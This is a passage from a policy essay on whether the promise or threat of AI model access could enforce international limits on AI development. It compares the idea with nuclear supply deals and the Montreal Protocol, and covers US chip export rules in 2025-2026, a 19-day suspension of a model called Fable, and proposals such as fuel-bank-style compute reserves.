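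The leverage works only on a country that wants what the supplier is selling. Iraq, North Korea and Israel all pursued nuclear weapons in secret without a nuclear power programme. American intelligence misjudged Iraq for this reason. In 1983 the CIA found no weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get the bomb by the 1990s, but Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely unnoticed. Similarly, the threat of losing API access would not deter a government with a hidden data centre, and the government's API requests would not reveal what it was training there.

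### What the ozone agreement offered

The Montreal Protocol is the more successful precedent. It required members to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could comply ten years later than everyone else. Rich countries had to give up CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

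Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. From 1990 they stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they stopped exporting the chemicals to them. The treaty extended the restrictions to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose both foreign customers and suppliers, and would lose more of them as more countries joined.

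China and India still refused to sign in 1987. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and they objected to paying for damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In London in 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. They set aside $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

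The timing is good evidence that money mattered to those two governments, but weaker evidence that money alone would have been enough, because the ban on exports to non-members was due to start within months of India's decision. South Korea also joined in 1992, and the trade restrictions were probably its stronger reason because it exported refrigerators and cars. Meanwhile, chemical companies were developing substitutes, which made it cheaper to comply. Because all these causes arose within about three years, nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

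The ozone treaty did two things that Article IV does not. Its fund paid for specific projects at an agreed cost, so a factory owner in India could see what joining was worth. The treaty also penalized states that stayed out, starting on a known date.

The United States' position on CFCs also differed from its position on AI. Its government expected the health benefits of phasing out CFCs, mainly fewer skin cancers, to far exceed the cost even if America acted alone. It did not need persuading to accept limits, and nobody thought that the last country to give up CFCs would dominate the others.

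### How well the comparisons fit AI

Four features of a technology affect how well this kind of bargain works.

| | Nuclear technology | Ozone-damaging chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can check | Uranium and plutonium, which inspectors weigh and sample | Factory output, and the gases in the atmosphere | Large data centres and chips, less easily what runs on them |
| Substitutes | Other sources of electricity, but nothing that replaces a bomb | Safer chemicals for most uses | Weaker models for most civilian work, but nothing that replaces a military lead |
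| Suppliers | Five main reactor exporters, who mostly follow common rules | A small number of chemical companies at first | Two leading countries that compete, and open models from many developers |
| From civilian to dangerous use | An enrichment or reprocessing plant | No step, as ordinary use does the damage | Sometimes a single request |

Compliance with the older agreements is easier to verify than compliance with an AI agreement would be. In 2018 scientists noticed that one type of CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No instrument could detect from another continent that someone had secretly trained an AI model.

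The ozone layer can also withstand some cheating. A factory that makes CFCs illegally for a few years adds a little to the damage, so the treaty could give poorer countries ten extra years without much more harm. But if one AI system above the ceiling could cause a catastrophe, a single member that complies late or cheats might be enough to cause one. A grace period would be safe only for rules about less dangerous models, or for countries far from the frontier.

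The comparison between AI and CFCs is strongest on substitutes. A hospital that uses a model with safeguards still gets nearly all its questions answered, just as one that replaces a CFC refrigerator still keeps its vaccines cold. The comparison fails for an army, because it would be giving up the capability it wanted.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Uranium for an ordinary reactor is enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent, while a bomb needs around 90 per cent. Closing that gap takes a plant that inspectors can look for. A shared AI model has no comparable gap, so only the supplier's safeguards separate useful requests from dangerous ones.

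The number of suppliers also matters because competition can weaken the conditions they attach to access. Miller cites research in which competition between nuclear exporters led to a "race to the bottom" in their conditions. If the United States asked Brazil for limits in exchange for a model and China offered one of similar quality without them, Brazil would have little reason to accept the American terms. Nuclear exporters eventually agreed on common rules, but the United States and China have no such agreement for AI.

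### America as a supplier since 2025

An American promise of access would come from a government that has changed its export rules several times in less than two years. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It gave 18 close partners almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, capped sales to most other countries, including Brazil, and continued to bar rivals such as China. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies were due to start complying.

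In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of an AI export programme. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and applications, and the government helps with financing. The programme is meant to spread American technology before Chinese technology becomes established. Buyers have to comply with American export controls, but they do not have to promise to limit their own AI development, so the programme is more like the strategic nuclear deals that Fuhrmann studied than like a treaty.

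Policy towards China changed direction more often. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier American limits. By August it was allowing them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let China buy the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share, and a rule permitting this followed in January 2026. Ten months later the administration restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, while Congress considered a permanent ban on selling the best ones.

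None of these openings depended on China accepting a limit on its models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that access depends on American politics and money, and that restraint would not have earned China more access. Brazil, which is not a US rival, faced a planned cap in January 2025, no cap in May, and a licence requirement by November 2026. Most of those rules lasted less time than it takes to plan and build a data centre.

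American officials could reply that the risks changed too. Models became much better at cyberattacks over those two years, and a government that never adjusted its rules would be careless. That is a fair defence of any single decision, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs to know what the rule will be in five years.

### The suspension of Fable

The suspension of Fable in June 2026 is the closest thing so far to a test of whether foreign users can rely on an American model. Foreign users lost access for 19 days. Americans also lost access, because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. Officials were worried about a bypass that had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

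Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could switch to an older Claude. A hospital that had built its software around Fable's abilities would have had worse service for almost three weeks, but its software probably would have kept working.

Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of test cases. It also says that rival models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the suspension did little to keep the ability from foreigners, and a customer who wanted it back quickly could have gone to a Chinese company.

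Reports differ on how much access foreign users regained. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, writes that global access to both models resumed. According to The Tech Portal's more detailed account, only Fable returned to everyone, while Mythos 5 was available to a limited number of vetted American organisations. The Tech Portal's account fits Anthropic's wider practice of restricting Mythos.

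The episode can be read as reassuring. The government found a possible danger, the company repaired it, and foreigners got Fable back within three weeks. But the foreign customers had done nothing wrong, and nothing they could have done would have kept the service running. A penalty that falls on countries whether or not they keep their promises gives them no reason to keep them. The suspension quickly set off a debate about AI sovereignty, according to Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*

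### Why the power to withdraw cuts both ways

A supplier can enforce a deal by threatening to withdraw access, but the threat also encourages the recipient to find its own supply, which would weaken the threat. This is a *commitment problem*. Both sides would do better if the supplier could commit to withdrawing access only when the recipient breaks the rules, but it can't easily prove that it will keep that commitment.

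A small calculation shows how the two effects interact. Let v be what access is worth to a country each year, and k the share of that value it could replace from its own supply if the service stopped. Breaking the agreement would gain it g a year. It keeps the agreement as long as

g < (1 − k) × v.

If access is worth 100 to a country that has no alternative, the deal can hold as long as the temptation to break it is worth less than 100. If the country could replace 60 per cent of that value on its own, the deal fails once the temptation exceeds 40.

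Now suppose that a backup supply costs c a year, and that the supplier withholds access for a fraction q of the time from a country that has kept its promises. The backup pays for itself if

q × k × v > c.

One suspension a year as long as Fable's makes q equal to 19 ÷ 365, or about 5.2 per cent. With k at 0.6 and v at 100, the backup saves about 3.1 a year, so the country should build it if it costs 3. If the suspension lasted only a week, the backup would save about 1.2, and the country would be better off relying on the supplier. Apart from the 19 days, these figures are invented, but they show that a supplier can lose much of its leverage through fairly short interruptions. Governments would probably react sooner than the formula implies, because losing a service suddenly does more harm than its average daily value suggests.

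Nuclear fuel buyers are better protected against a cutoff than buyers of AI access. A reactor typically runs for one to two years before it needs refuelling, and its owner can store a spare load, so a dispute can last for months before the reactor has to shut down. An AI supplier can cut off an API within hours, and the customer can't stockpile answers to questions that haven't come up yet.

Jewell, Vetier and Garcia Cabrera studied nuclear cooperation agreements from 2000 to 2015 and found that countries often justify nuclear power as a source of energy security, although it makes most of them dependent on a few suppliers for the long term. AI customers can switch suppliers more easily, which protects them and reduces the supplier's leverage.

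Iran is the classic example of a customer that cites a broken promise to argue that it must enrich its own uranium. In the 1970s it invested in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, and expected a share of the output. It received none after the 1979 revolution, and Iranian officials have cited this ever since. The argument is self-serving, since Iran also had a secret weapons programme, but the suppliers' failure to deliver made it easier to believe.

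In North Korea, both sides failed to keep the bargain. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, the first planned for 2003, but construction ran years late. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. In early 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The reactors were never finished. The delays gave North Korea a reason to stop complying, and its cheating gave the suppliers a reason to stop delivering. This is a likely way for an AI agreement to end if the promised models keep arriving late.

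### Guarantees and shared ownership

Proposals to solve the nuclear version of this problem go back decades. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes a revival of interest in fuel guarantees and in American agreements meant to limit the spread of fuel-making plants. The IAEA now runs one such guarantee, a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that received its first fuel in 2019. A member whose supply is cut off for political reasons can buy from the bank if it is complying with its safeguards. The commitment problem involves both political cutoffs and cutoffs for violations, and the bank protects members only against the first.

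An AI treaty could copy the idea by giving an international operator a reserve of compute and a copy of an approved model, perhaps one generation old. If a supplier cut off Brazil without the agreed evidence, the operator would provide the service instead. In the calculation above, this lowers q without raising k, so Brazil has less need for its own backup and still has much to lose by cheating. The operator would need very good security against theft. The supplier's government would also have to give up the power to block the reserve, which Washington would dislike most.

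Joint ownership is a more ambitious solution. Paine and Cochran, in *A Fuel Cycle Association Would Encourage and Reward Strong NPT Compliance* (2011), defend a plan for an international association to lease the sites where countries make nuclear fuel. They insist that host countries would give up no more sovereignty than they do in an ordinary international contract. Customers would agree to buy only from certified plants, so a government that built its own uncertified one would reveal its intentions early. Getting enough suppliers and customers to join could take a very long time.

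Eurodif shows that owning a share of a facility does not guarantee access to what it produces. Iran had a share in the plant, but the plant was in France. A country that owned a tenth of a jointly run data centre in Texas would be in much the same position if Washington ordered the operator to stop serving foreigners. Ownership protects members better if the centre is in a country that neither America nor China controls, and if the other owners would also suffer from a cut-off. For now, the chips would still come from an American company, so the centre would gradually fall behind if exports stopped.

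Stauffacher suggests reserving time for poorer countries in existing data centres, and paying for regional ones through development banks and the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. He also distinguishes between kinds of independence, which helps with the commitment problem. Controlling its own data centres and cloud services mainly makes a country harder to disrupt, and he considers this largely compatible with international rules, unlike an ambition to train frontier models. A treaty could therefore help members run their own data centres in the hope that they lose interest in frontier training. But the formula applies to both kinds of independence, because a country that can run a good open model at home also has less to fear from losing the shared one.

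Arranging access through several suppliers would be cheaper than setting up a jointly owned centre. If each of two suppliers had an independent 5 per cent chance of cutting a country off in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 0.25 per cent. Two American companies would not be independent, since one order from Washington could stop both. An American and a Chinese supplier would be nearly independent, but a country that broke the rules could then expect one of them to keep serving it, unless both governments had promised to cut off violators together.

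The Montreal Protocol contains a remedy that AI proposals have largely ignored. A developing country that did not receive the promised money or technology could notify the treaty's secretariat that it was unable to meet its obligations. The members then had to decide what to do, and they could not start non-compliance proceedings against the country until they had decided, which gave rich countries a reason to pay on time.

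If a member of an AI treaty lost its API access, the treaty could not safely release it from a ban on dangerous training runs. The treaty could suspend the member's lesser duties, such as a restriction on buying other countries' AI products, or make the supplier pay compensation for each day of an unjustified cut-off. The compensation would have to come from money deposited in advance, since a government that breaks its promise of access may also break its promise to pay.
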